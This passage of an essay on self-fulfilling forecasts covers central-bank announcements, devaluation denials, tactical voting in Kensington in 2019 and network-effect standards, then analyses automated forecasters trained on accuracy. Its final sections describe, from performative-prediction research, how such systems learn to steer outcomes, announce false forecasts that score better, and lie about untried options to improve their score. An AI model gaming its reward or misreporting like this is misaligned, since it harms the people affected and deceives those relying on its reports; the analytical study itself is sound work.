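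On 6 September the ECB gave the details of the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions. It would buy bonds with one to three years left to run, without a fixed limit, issued by any country that accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. Draghi explained that parts of the euro area were in a bad equilibrium, in which fears were self-fulfilling. By the end of the year, Spain's ten-year rate was a little over 5% and Italy's about 4.5%. The ECB never bought any bonds under the programme.

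In 2013, the economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji published evidence that the crisis had been partly self-fulfilling. They compared euro members with countries that had similar debts but their own currencies. In 2010 and 2011, interest rates in Spain, Italy and other struggling euro members rose much more than the growth of their debts could explain, while rates in the countries with their own currencies did not. After Draghi's announcements, rates fell most where they had risen most, although the debts were still growing.

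This pattern doesn't prove that a panic had ended. A guarantee from a rich institution lowers the interest rate even for a borrower who can't repay, because the guarantor takes on the loss. It would also lower rates most where they were highest. Later events fit a panic better, since Spain and Italy kept paying their debts without using the programme. But from 2015 the ECB bought large amounts of their bonds to raise inflation, so the years since then are a less clear test.

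The more important objection is that the promised purchases lowered rates and Draghi's forecast had no effect. The evidence mostly supports this. European leaders had been pledging to protect the euro area since February 2010, but rates had kept rising. Investors lost confidence again on 2 August, when Draghi repeated his determination without a programme to back it. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza later estimated that the three announcements together lowered two-year rates in Spain and Italy by about two percentage points, at a maturity the programme covered.

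Yet the ECB never had to act on its unlimited promise to buy bonds, so purchases can't have been what mattered. It had earlier bought more than €200 billion of bonds under a programme it described as limited and temporary, and the crisis had continued. Investors responded more to the promise than they had to those purchases. In the example, a limited programme leaves lenders unsure whether the money will last, so it may not remove the bad equilibrium.

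Draghi's statement is weak evidence that a trusted forecaster can choose between two equilibria by announcing one of them, because he changed what would happen if investors panicked, much as deposit insurance does. He could do so because the ECB creates euros, whereas a central bank defending a falling currency has to spend foreign money, which it can't create.

Even a central bank that can create the money it needs to defend an exchange rate may decide to stop. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised to buy unlimited foreign currency to keep the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. On 12 January 2015 its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, described this limit as a pillar of its policy. Three days later the bank abandoned it, and the franc soon rose to about one euro.

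### When news from a central bank leaves one equilibrium

Recent research suggests that a central bank may be able to select an equilibrium with forecasts, not only with promises. Many central banks raise interest rates when inflation rises. Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed in 1975 that a policy of setting interest rates can be consistent with many paths of inflation, each of which comes about if people expect it.

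*Controlling Inflation with Central Bank News* (Kokonas, Rousakis and Smyrniotis, 2025) studies a model in which the central bank has some private information about next period's productivity. When the bank sets a different interest rate from the one its usual rule implies, people infer what it knows. After a surprise rise, they conclude that the bank expects a stronger economy, so they expect higher output. Producers must make their decisions before they see the surprise, which rules out one type of inflation path. The change in consumers' expectations then determines which one of the remaining paths occurs.

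Several equilibria return if the central bank makes a binding commitment that contains no news about the economy, if its surprises convey no information, or if another institution publishes the news. When the bank's surprises do convey information, there is a single equilibrium, however large the error in the bank's signal. Statements that convey news, which Campbell and colleagues call Delphic, therefore select the equilibrium in this model, while binding commitments, which they call Odyssean, don't. The reverse seems to have happened in 2012.

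The two cases differ in what causes the extra equilibria. Spain's lenders feared something the ECB could promise to prevent. In the model, nobody fears a default or a run, and a promise about future interest rates gives people no reason to expect one path of inflation rather than another. Kokonas and colleagues also leave aside coordination among many people and assume that the public believes the central bank, so their result doesn't show whether people would trust a central bank that had a reason to exaggerate.

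The model depends on a finding by Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, who reported in 2018 that forecasters expect higher growth after the US central bank raises interest rates unexpectedly. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson have since argued that forecasters and the central bank may be responding to the same good economic news. If Bauer and Swanson are right, the public learns little from the rate rises that it couldn't have learned elsewhere, and the mechanism is weaker than in the model.

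### Denying a devaluation

British ministers have often had to answer questions about devaluation with far fewer resources than the ECB. In 1949 the pound was fixed at $4.03, and foreign buyers were delaying purchases of British goods because they expected the price in dollars to fall. The delay cost Britain dollars it needed to defend the peg, so expecting a devaluation made one more likely. The chancellor, Stafford Cripps, repeatedly denied that he would devalue, and told the Commons in July that the government had not the slightest intention of doing so. On 18 September he cut the pound to $2.80.

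Cripps opposed devaluation in July, and the cabinet agreed to it only at the end of August, so his July denial was probably sincere. It could also have been self-fulfilling. If foreign buyers had believed him and placed their orders, Britain would have earned more dollars and the peg would have been easier to defend. It is doubtful that this would have saved the peg, since many economists and officials thought the pound was badly overvalued. If they were right, the denial was a sincere but mistaken forecast about a peg outside the middle range.

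Suppose instead that a minister has already chosen a date to devalue and will keep to it whatever people believe. The response function is then flat, and "we will not devalue" is false however many people trust it. She knows this when she says it, so her denial is a lie, not a self-fulfilling forecast. It is harder to defend than the lie of the doctor who tells a patient that recovery is certain, because the doctor's lie at least makes recovery more likely.

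A successful lie might protect the reserves by keeping people from selling before the devaluation, but it mostly moves the loss from the public to the people who believed the minister. In 1949, someone abroad who trusted a denial and kept £1,000 instead of exchanging it for $4,030 would have had $2,800 after the devaluation. The British public would have saved the $1,230 that person lost. When a forecaster truthfully reassures a bank's depositors, by contrast, they all gain at no one's expense.

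Cripps argued in his defence that a responsible minister could only have denied it. William Waldegrave, the minister responsible for open government, went further in March 1994, telling a parliamentary committee that in exceptional cases a minister has to say something untrue in the House of Commons, and that the House understood this and had always accepted it. His example was James Callaghan in 1967, though Callaghan had refused either to confirm or to deny the rumour about a loan.

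Waldegrave's defence has a practical flaw, because if Parliament understands that ministers lie about devaluation, currency traders do too. Suppose traders think there is a 50% chance that the government has decided to devalue. If any chancellor would deny it, a denial leaves their estimate at 50%. In Obstfeld's example, an estimate above 40% that the other trader would sell was enough to start an attack, and a trader who knows that the government will devalue anyway has reason to sell whether or not others do. If half of the chancellors who had decided to devalue would refuse to lie, a denial would lower the estimate to 33%, and if all of them would refuse, it would lower it to zero.

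The exception therefore does the most harm to a chancellor who intends to keep the peg and could save it if people believed her. A strict rule against lying would help her, but a chancellor who had decided to devalue would then reveal her decision by declining to answer, unless ministers always declined. In March 1997 the Commons resolved that ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament should offer to resign, and made no exception for devaluation. By then the question mattered less in Britain, because the pound had floated since 1992.

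## Who may choose when people disagree about the best outcome

Traders who attack a currency peg gain at the public's expense, and a minister who defends it is doing her job by taking the public's side. An independent forecaster has no such duty, which hardly matters when everyone wants the same outcome, as depositors at a sound bank do. But when each accurate forecast would benefit different people, the forecaster's choice decides who gains.

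### Two standards and 100 users

A file format or a messaging service is worth more to each user when more people use it, which economists call a network effect. In 1985 Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed that several expectations about such a product can each prove correct, because buyers choose partly by how many others they expect to buy it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied how firms move from an old standard to a new one. If every firm knows that all the others prefer the new standard, the last firm to decide will switch if the rest have, so the firm before it can safely switch, and so on back to the first. If firms are unsure of one another's preferences, each may wait for another to start, and all may keep a standard they would rather leave. Farrell and Saloner found that talking to one another solves this problem when firms agree, but can make it worse when they don't.

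Suppose 100 people must each choose standard A or standard B. Each gains 0.1 for every person who uses the same standard, including themselves, and another 2 for using the one they prefer. Sixty prefer A and 40 prefer B.

| Outcome | Each person who prefers A | Each person who prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses A | 12 | 10 | 1,120 |
| Everyone uses B | 10 | 12 | 1,080 |
| Everyone uses the standard they prefer | 8 | 6 | 720 |

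The first two outcomes are both equilibria, because anyone who left the common standard to use their favourite alone would get 2.1 instead of 10. A trusted forecaster could therefore announce that everyone will use A, or that everyone will use B, and be right. If she announces A, the 60 gain 2 each and the 40 lose 2 each, compared with B.

The third outcome is not quite an equilibrium. A person who prefers B gets 6 by staying with it and 6.1 by joining the 60 users of A, a gain of 0.1. The gain from switching rises to 0.3 after one person has moved and to 2.1 after ten. Each switch gives the others more reason to follow, and this adoption cascade ends with everyone using A.

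A forecaster who tried to stay neutral by predicting an even split could start this cascade. If people believed that 50 people would use each standard, each would choose their favourite, so 60 would use A. If she then corrected her forecast to 60, those who prefer B would do slightly better by switching, and everyone would use A.

A has the largest total gain and would also win a vote. But the two methods can disagree. If those who prefer B valued it at 4 instead of 2, universal B would total 1,160 and universal A would still total 1,120, although 60 people out of 100 would vote for A. A forecaster who means to announce "the best outcome" has to decide whether to count votes or add up gains, and the public won't be able to tell from the forecast which she did.

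With the original figures, the 60 people who prefer A could compensate the 40 who prefer B and still be better off than under universal B. If each of the 60 paid about 1.33, each of the 40 could receive 2. Those who prefer B would then have 12, as much as under universal B, and those who prefer A would have about 10.67, more than the 10 they would get under universal B. But a forecaster has no power to collect the payments.

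### Elections with two challengers

Elections present a similar choice when two candidates compete to be the main challenger to a third. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) note that a vote affects the result only if two candidates are close to a tie for first place. Voters therefore consider which pairs of candidates are likely to be in contention, as well as whom they prefer. In a voting equilibrium, people vote according to their preferences and these perceptions, and the result justifies the perceptions. The perceptions are then a fixed point, which a trusted poll can supply.

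A hypothetical constituency has 40 Conservative voters, 30 who prefer Labour to the Liberal Democrats, and 30 who prefer the Liberal Democrats to Labour. The last two groups would accept either party to keep the Conservative out. If everyone believes that the contest is between the Conservative and Labour, the Liberal Democrats' supporters vote Labour, which wins by 60 to 40. The Liberal Democrat wins by the same margin if everyone believes that the Conservative's main rival is the Liberal Democrat. In a third equilibrium, people expect the two challengers to finish level, so neither group has a clear reason to switch, and the Conservative wins with 40 votes to 30 and 30.

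A forecaster can thus help either challenger or neither, and each choice disappoints somebody. Uniting the majority seems best, since 60 of the 100 people want it, but the other 40 would much prefer a divided majority.

Myatt (2007), in *Theory of Strategic Voting*, points out that voters in models like this coordinate completely only because the models assume that everyone knows the electoral situation and knows that the others know it. Real voters know much less than these models assume.

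### Tactical-voting advice in Kensington

In the British general election of December 2019, opponents of Brexit had reason to unite against the Conservatives. In England their choice was usually between Labour and the Liberal Democrats, both of which offered a second referendum. Several websites told them how to vote in each constituency. Nicholls and Hayton, in *Splitting the tactical vote?*, treat this as a coordination game in which voters need to choose the same candidate, and that candidate must be able to win.

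In 2017, Labour's Emma Dent Coad won Kensington, in west London, by 20 votes, the closest result in England. The Liberal Democrats were far behind on 12%. Their candidate in 2019 was Sam Gyimah, a former Conservative minister. The campaign group Best for Britain estimated opinion in each seat by combining a large national survey with data about who lived there. It first advised Kensington voters to back Gyimah. The Independent reported that Labour accused the group of giving voters "bogus advice".

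A local poll in November gave the recommendation some support. It put the Conservatives on 36%, the Liberal Democrats on 33% and Labour on 27%, according to Full Fact's *How many horses in Kensington?* (2019). The pollsters also asked how people would vote if only two parties had a realistic chance. The Liberal Democrats beat the Conservatives in such a contest, but Labour lost to the Conservatives by 41% to 50%, according to Dixon's *Vote Lib Dem in Kensington to stop the Tories*.

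These questions come close to measuring a response function. The answers suggest that voters could have made either Labour or the Liberal Democrats the main challenger, but that only the Liberal Democrats would then have beaten the Conservatives. Dixon concluded that a vote for Labour "will be wasted", and Gyimah tweeted that only his party could stop the Conservatives. Full Fact replied that nobody tells voters in the polling booth which parties have a realistic chance, and that the plain figures showed all three parties in contention.

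The advice never became unanimous. Midway through the campaign, OnLondon's *Election 2019* (2019) found two sites recommending Gyimah, two recommending Dent Coad and one recommending neither. Best for Britain later switched to Labour as the polls changed. Dent Coad told Honeycombe-Foster (2019), in *ELECTION 2019*, that no site was still backing Gyimah. But on 10 December, two days before the vote, another campaign, Remain United, was recommending him. According to The Canary (2019), a left-wing site that favoured Labour, a rival adviser pointed out that this contradicted Remain United's own figures. Remain United then published new figures, which it said took account of local polling, and kept its recommendation.

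The Conservative, Felicity Buchan, won. UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Kensington on 12 December 2019* records 16,768 votes for her, 16,618 for Dent Coad and 9,312 for Gyimah. If 151 of Gyimah's voters had chosen Dent Coad instead, Labour would have kept the seat.

Dent Coad's supporters blamed the websites. Woodcock (2019), in *Kensington election result*, adds that the parties backing a referendum won 60.5% of the vote between them. That total exaggerates what a united opposition could have achieved, because the Liberal Democrats' supporters in the November poll split equally between Labour and the Conservatives on the assumption that Gyimah had no chance. However, people who consult a website about stopping the Conservatives probably aren't typical of those supporters, and only 151 of them would have had to switch to Labour to change the result.

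Hanretty, in *Tactical voting advice sites*, estimates the effect of Best for Britain's advice across the country. He compares seats where the Liberal Democrats were just ahead of the next pro-referendum party in its figures, and so were endorsed, with seats where they were just behind. The two groups were otherwise alike, so the endorsement should account for the difference in how the Liberal Democrats' vote changed, which was about four and a half percentage points. In Kensington that would be nearly 2,000 votes, 13 times the winning margin. But Best for Britain had withdrawn its endorsement of Gyimah there before polling day, and its later advice would have helped Labour. Nicholls and Hayton conclude that nobody knows whether the first recommendation changed the result.

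Advice with that much influence can still do harm. In the constituency with 40, 30 and 30 voters, moving 4.5 points from Labour to the Liberal Democrats leaves the Conservative ahead, with 40 to the Liberal Democrats' 34.5 and Labour's 25.5. The endorsement strengthens the Liberal Democrats too little for them to win, and it reduces Labour's chances.

Nicholls and Hayton think tactical voting sites are more likely to divide tactical voters than to unite them. Many voters back whichever acceptable party did better last time, and only 6% of people in one survey had used the websites. A site's advice therefore adds nothing if it matches the last result, and if it differs, it conflicts with what most tactical voters will do anyway. This view seems a little too strong given Hanretty's estimate, since a site can help when the last result gives no clear answer. In Kensington, though, the last result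 was clear, and Best for Britain's first recommendation went against it.

### Four ways to wrong people by steering them

Critics also accused Best for Britain of favouring the Liberal Democrats. Left Foot Forward's *Best for Britain overestimated Lib Dems in 2017 tactical voting advice* (2019) reports a competing site's finding that Labour came second to the Conservatives in 35 seats where Best for Britain had recommended the Liberal Democrats in 2017. The site found no such errors in the group's recommendations of Labour. VICE (2019) reported that the group's head, Naomi Smith, was a long-standing Liberal Democrat. But Hanretty notes that a former Labour minister chaired the group, and thinks some of the scepticism came from misunderstanding its method. The fact that the errors favoured one party is a good reason to check the method, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended them.

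The accusation combines several complaints that Ortmann separates in his account of what can be wrong with steering people by means of a prediction.

Hiding that one is steering, which he calls act obfuscation, is wrong even if the prediction comes true. An analyst who wants A to win and publishes "everyone will use A" as ordinary market research misrepresents the service she is providing. Best for Britain openly opposed the Conservatives and called its last round of advice *Final tactical vote recommendations to stop a Boris Johnson majority*. If it had also been trying to help one opposition party against another, it would have been hiding that aim.

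Whether the second complaint applies, that the forecaster has taken a role nobody gave them, depends on who the forecaster is. Ortmann's example of someone who does have the role is a wartime politician who declares that "we will win the war". Everyone can see that she is trying to raise morale, which is part of her job. An analyst whose readers asked only for information about the market does not have their permission to choose their standard for them.

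A forecaster may also misdescribe the situation. Gyimah's claim that only his party could stop the Conservatives presented one of several possibilities as a fact about Kensington. Similarly, an analyst who says that B has no future suggests that B will fail because of its quality, when it would have succeeded if she had predicted success.

A forecaster may override people who want another outcome. In Ortmann's example, if pandemic modellers had brought about restrictions by choosing a frightening forecast, people who thought the restrictions too harmful would have been overruled without a chance to argue their case.

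| Wrong | Announcing that a sound bank will survive | Announcing that everyone will use A |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the steering | Yes, if she presents it as a report on the bank's accounts | Yes, if she presents it as market research |
| Taking a role | Yes, unless she has a mandate | Yes, and it is more serious because she is choosing between interests |
| Misdescribing the situation | Only if she denies that a run was possible | Only if she says that B could not have won |
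| Overriding people | No, because all the depositors want survival | Yes, 40 people if she announces A and 60 if she announces B |

The main difference is in the last row. A forecaster can avoid hiding or misdescribing anything by choosing her words carefully, and she can get permission so that she doesn't take a role she wasn't given. But whichever standard she announces, somebody would have preferred the other.

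Ortmann calls all of this paternalism. The word fits the bank example well, because the forecaster acts for the depositors' own good. It fits the standards example only if people would otherwise each use their own favourite, because then even those who prefer B gain 4 each from universal A. If everyone would otherwise use B, a forecaster who announces A favours one group over another, which needs a stronger justification than a claim to know what is good for people.

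### What openness can repair

The obvious remedy is for the forecaster to say what she is doing. She might announce, "Either standard could win. I have chosen to predict A because more of you prefer it, and I expect you to follow." This discloses her choice and describes the situation correctly.

A forecast may stop being a prediction once everyone knows that the forecaster chose it to produce the outcome. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a fully informed group cannot deliberately bring about a self-fulfilling prediction, because the group would know that the forecast was a step towards causing the outcome and not a report of something independent of the forecast. Anyone who brings about such a prediction on purpose therefore relies on somebody else being confused about it.

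That is right about a forecaster who presents her choice as a discovery, but it seems too strict about one who explains that she chose. Suppose she says, "You will all use A, because each of you now has reason to expect the others to." Her statement can still be true or false. It would be false if half the users ignored her, so she needs evidence that they won't. Whether or not we call it a prediction, what matters is whether people will act on it once they know how she chose it.

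Laboratory bank runs give some reason to think that depositors will follow a forecast even if the forecaster discloses that she chose it from several that would have come true. Many participants acted on forecasts they knew were random, although no large group kept doing so. But telling depositors that she could equally well have predicted a run could also alarm them, by reminding them that one is possible. If the disclosure raised their estimate of the chance of a run above about 35%, it would cause the bank to fail.

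In the case of the two standards, openness doesn't resolve the main complaint. The 40 people who prefer B now know that the forecaster chose against them and why, but they still lose 2 each. Anyone who used B alone would get only 2.1, and even if all 40 used B, they would get 6 each instead of 10. Openness does give them time to object, or to ask for compensation or a vote, before everyone has committed to A.

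### Recommendations that people have reason to follow

If people will act on the statement once they understand it, the forecaster can openly recommend an outcome instead of calling it a forecast. In 1974, Robert Aumann worked out the conditions under which people have reason to follow such advice. Suppose an adviser uses a lottery whose odds everyone knows to pick a plan for the group, then tells each person only their own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if nobody, after learning their part, can expect to gain by departing from it while the others follow theirs.

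The simplest version for the two standards is a public coin toss. The adviser announces that everyone should use A if the coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. Either way, each person does best to follow if the others do. Before the toss, everyone can expect 11. The total averages 1,100, which is 20 less than the total from always choosing A, but nobody can complain that the adviser favoured one side. If the same people face many such choices, each group will get its preferred outcome about half the time.

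Private advice can achieve results that no accurate public forecast could. In one of the climate games described earlier, each country would most like only the other to cut its emissions, but badly wants to avoid neither cutting. Suppose each country gets 6 if both cut and nothing if neither does. If only one cuts, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. A public forecast that both will cut would not come true, because each country would keep emitting to try to get 7 instead of 6. The two outcomes in which only one country cuts are equilibria, and tossing a coin to choose between them gives each country an average of 4.5.

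Now suppose an adviser chooses, with equal chances, among "both cut", "only the first cuts" and "only the second cuts", and tells each country only what it should do. A country told to cut knows that the other is equally likely to be cutting or carrying on. It gets an average of 4 by following the advice and 3.5 by ignoring it. A country told to carry on knows that the other will cut, so it gets 7 by following the advice and 6 by ignoring it. Both therefore follow the advice. They average 5 each, and both cut one time in three. The adviser can publish her whole method, but must not reveal to one country what she has told the other.

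In all these cases, people need to believe that the others will follow the recommendation. If everyone expects the adviser to be ignored, ignoring her is also an equilibrium. How much trust she needs depends partly on which standard she recommends. People will switch to the standard they like less if they expect at least 60 others to use it, but not if they expect fewer. The 60 people who prefer A are therefore enough to get a person who prefers B to switch. But only 40 people prefer B, so a person who prefers A will switch only if they expect at least 20 others who prefer A to follow the recommendation too. An adviser therefore needs less trust to carry out the majority's preference than the minority's, even when the minority cares more.

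Rival advisers can stop people from coordinating, even when people trust each of them. Nicholls and Hayton use the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two strangers who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Many people he asked chose the clock at Grand Central Terminal. If several websites started recommending other places, fewer strangers would find each other. Jon Worth, who compared the advice of tactical voting websites, first backed the Liberal Democrats in York Outer in his own voting guide. He then switched to Labour to avoid "extra confusion", because agreement between advisers was more useful to tactical voters than his own opinion.

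An open recommendation can also share the gains between groups. Burnell, in *Final 'vote swap' push in two key London marginal seats*, describes a proposal that Liberal Democrats in Kensington vote Labour and Labour supporters in the neighbouring Cities of London and Westminster vote Liberal Democrat, so that each party would gain support in one seat. Because ballots are secret, neither side could check whether the other had kept the bargain. The Conservatives won both seats.

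### Mistakes that leave no trace

Tactical voters in Kensington could at least see that the advice had failed. People who follow a self-fulfilling forecast get no such warning. King and Mertens call the faults of such forecasts "errors without error signals", and illustrate them with two imaginary police captains. Both receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, and neither knows that a software bug has made the predictions practically random. The first captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. They record more crime because more of them are there to see it, so the predictions appear to come true. The second sends different officers to those places each day, but no more of them than before. Recorded crime doesn't match the predictions, so she starts looking for the fault.

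The first captain is worse off than if she had no check, because she has carefully compared the predictions with the results, found that they agree, and will probably trust the next predictions more. If analysts also use her crime figures to produce those predictions, the error will enter the data as well. King and Mertens distinguish these two kinds of feedback because the first changes only how much people rely on the predictions, while the second changes the predictions themselves.

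It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. The analysts can say that they only predicted crime, and the captain can say that she only acted on what she expected to happen. Both treat recorded crime as something outside their influence, although together they produce it.

King and Mertens are mainly concerned with people who don't realise they are influencing the outcome. A forecaster who knowingly announces A has avoided that mistake, but the public still can't judge her by the result. If people believe her, everyone uses A, whether she chose it after a careful survey, because she owns shares in the company that makes it, or because she misread her notes. Her apparent success may then win her more trust and make her next choice even more decisive.

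### Mandates, published rules and sealed forecasts

People can't tell from the outcome why the forecaster chose it, so any check has to be made on her before she speaks, or on forecasts that nobody hears.

A mandate settles who may choose. The users of the two standards, or a committee representing both groups, could appoint the forecaster and dismiss her if she served them badly. This answers the complaint that she took the role without being asked, and it gives the people who lose some say in how the choice is made. However, a mandate covers only those who gave it. People who consult a tactical-voting site have asked for its advice, but the Conservative voters it is trying to defeat have not. That may be acceptable in an election, because both sides are free to organise and the votes still decide the result.

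A forecaster without a mandate can publish her selection rule before she knows whom it will favour. She might promise to survey all the users, publish their answers, and announce the standard most of them prefer, provided that everyone would have reason to use it. Anyone could repeat the count to check whether she kept her promise. Such a rule goes further than requiring her to set aside her own preferences, because it also specifies whose preferences count.

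The choice of rule still favours somebody. If 60 people prefer A, a majority rule selects A even if those who prefer B care twice as much. A rule that adds up people's gains would take that into account, but it would give everyone a reason to exaggerate their gains. Majority rule is cruder, but in a vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less.

Neither a mandate nor a published rule shows whether she forecasts well. To test that, she could leave some forecasts sealed with a third party until the outcomes are known. A forecast that nobody has read can't fulfil itself, so its accuracy reflects what she knew. If people always believe her announcements about standards, she will be right 20 times out of 20, but so would an equally trusted person who tossed a coin. With sealed forecasts, the coin-tosser would be right about ten times out of 20. A score of 14 would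 be better but not conclusive, because a coin-tosser does at least that well about 6% of the time.

The third party has to open every forecast, or the forecaster could seal many and reveal only the successes. Choosing at random which forecasts to seal would also help. If her published forecasts came true every time and her sealed ones 70% of the time, the difference would show roughly how much her announcements were contributing. King and Mertens similarly note that a controlled trial can expose a self-fulfilling prediction by including cases where nobody uses it, but that practical decisions are often too urgent for a trial. A forecaster also shouldn't seal her forecast for a bank that she could save by speaking, so she would have to build up this record on cases where silence would do little harm.

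Sealed forecasts test whether the forecaster can predict what people will do when she says nothing. When she announces a standard, she also needs to know whether people will believe her and whether the outcome will last once they act on it. A good record of sealed forecasts is only indirect evidence that she can judge this, and it gives her no special authority to decide whether 60 people or 40 should get the standard they prefer.

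## What a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy announces

Engineers often train automated forecasters on accuracy alone, and buyers judge them by it. Some self-fulfilling forecasts are easier to get right than others, and this training pushes a system towards those, whoever they hurt. The system may still look like the neutral forecaster that a divided public needs, because it owns no shares in the company behind a standard and loses no savings if a bank fails.

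### Why certainty scores better

To reward accuracy, developers need a scoring rule, a formula that sets a forecaster's reward based on the forecast and what then happened. A common choice is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the announced chance and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who announces a 60% chance that a bank will fail scores 0.16 if it fails and 0.36 if it survives.

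If the forecaster announces a chance p and the true chance is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is one half. A forecaster who can't affect the event can reduce only the first term, so she does best by announcing what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if it has this property. A forecaster whose announcement changes q can also reduce the second term, by making the event more predictable.

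Suppose a bank will fail with a 60% chance if the forecaster announces 60%, and with a 95% chance if she announces 95%. Both forecasts are correct, so the first term is zero for each. The second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, which therefore scores about five times better. If a failure costs as much as a run on the bank with 100 depositors, the depositors take home 127.2 on average after the 60% forecast and 103.4 after the 95% forecast. The score does not measure this difference.

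Following the score is also different from announcing the most likely outcome. Suppose the two accurate forecasts are a 10% and a 95% chance that the bank fails, and the background chance of failure is 20%. Someone who announced the most likely outcome would predict survival and choose 10%. A system trained on the Brier score would choose 95%, because that forecast has the lower, and so better, average score (0.0475 rather than 0.09). If the lower forecast were 2%, its average score would be about 0.02, and the same system would choose it and save the bank. The background chance doesn't affect either comparison of scores.

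### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of achieving a low error. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and steering means moving the world to where it is easier to predict. They split the error of a new forecast into its error under current conditions and the change in that error once people respond to the forecast.

In the example, suppose the system has been announcing 60% and its developers consider switching to 95%. Banks like this one now fail 60% of the time. At that rate, a forecast of 95% would have an average score of 0.35² + 0.24 = 0.3625, worse than the present 0.24. Once the newspapers print 95%, the chance of failure rises to 95%, and the average score falls by 0.315 to 0.0475.

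A developer who tested the new forecast on past data would therefore reject it as a mistake, but one who let the system publish different forecasts and learn from the resulting scores could end up with it. So two systems "trained for accuracy" can be quite different, and a buyer who wants to know whether a system is likely to steer events has to ask how its developers measured accuracy.

### When a false forecast scores best

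So far the system has chosen only among forecasts that would come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that a false forecast can score better than any of them. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a chance p, the chance of a run becomes

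p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last part is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these three forecasts are accurate. The Brier score ranks them and two inaccurate forecasts as follows.

| Chance of a run announced | Chance that follows | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is about five percentage points too high, and it makes a run more likely than any accurate forecast would.

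Starting from an accurate forecast, a small exaggeration towards certainty nearly always improves (lowers) the average score. For example, if the system announces 91% instead of 90%, the chance of a run rises to about 90.6%. The forecast is now about 0.4 points too high, which adds only 0.00001 to the average score because the error is squared. But the run is also slightly more predictable, which takes off 0.005.

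Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it is 0% or 100%. This can happen even when only one forecast would be accurate. Suppose the event's actual chance is always 35% plus half the announced chance. Only a forecast of 70% is accurate, and its average score is 0.21. Announcing 100% makes the event 85% likely and gets a better average score of 0.15. When outcomes respond this strongly to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by as much as 25 percentage points.

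All this assumes that the system accounts for its own influence. The same paper points out that a system trained only on historical data may never learn to do so.

### Scoring rules that make exaggeration expensive

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast can choose a proper scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as she likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, so that the penalty for misstating a probability is always a large multiple of what the forecaster could gain by steering the outcome.

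The rule's penalties are very uneven. Suppose the outcome never moves by more than the forecast does, and the designer wants forecasts to be within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth. The rule then penalizes a small mistake near two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. A system trained on such a rule might forecast badly near one half because the rule would hardly penalize its mistakes there. The paper proves that every scoring rule that achieves this kind of accuracy has a similar defect.

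Even this rule doesn't leave the system neutral between accurate forecasts. In the bank example, the system does best by announcing about a 90% chance of whichever outcome the designer lists first, whether that is "run" or "survival". She might never suspect that the order matters. If she did know, she could list the better outcome first, but she would then be indirectly choosing to announce the best outcome, and would need to know which outcome was best for every question.

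If a question has three possible answers, such as whether a bank will survive, fail or be taken over, no proper scoring rule solves the problem for every response function of a given strength. Whichever rule the designer chooses, errors up to a certain size remain possible, and where the forecast's influence is weak, that size grows at least in proportion to the influence.

### Training a system not to steer

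Developers can also stop rewarding influence. They fit the system to observed outcomes, publish its forecasts, observe the new outcomes, and fit it again, always treating the latest outcomes as fixed. If the forecasts eventually stop changing, the final forecast is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer, because it would report honestly and wouldn't choose between accurate forecasts to further any goal. A prediction market in which every trader is small gives a similar result.

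The starting point then determines which accurate forecast the system reaches. In the newspaper example, a system that starts by announcing a 55% chance of a run will drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% will climb to 90%. This is better than a system that always announces that a run is certain, but the bank's survival still depends on a setting that an engineer may have picked for convenience.

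Calibration doesn't determine which outcome to bring about either, and Perdomo shows how badly a calibrated forecaster can score. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than announced if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a figure just above it is calibrated, but her average Brier score is about 0.25, no better than if she always said 50%. Announcing 0% or 100% would score 0.01.

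Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. His example also shows why steering for accuracy isn't enough. If the event is a bank failure, the bank has a 1% chance of failing when the forecaster announces 0% and a 99% chance when the forecaster announces 100%, but both forecasts get the same score. He notes that developers could instead use a formula that rewards a particular outcome, but they would then have to say which outcome they wanted.

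### Forecasters who compete

A decision-maker who relies on conditional forecasts faces a related problem. Suppose a minister can choose between two plans to rescue a bank. Plan A has a 70% chance of working, and plan B has a 5% chance. If her forecaster reports this honestly, she chooses plan A, and his average Brier score is 0.21. If he falsely says that plan A has only a 1% chance of working, she chooses plan B, and his honest forecast for that plan gets a better average score of 0.0475. His lie isn't discovered because she never tries plan A.

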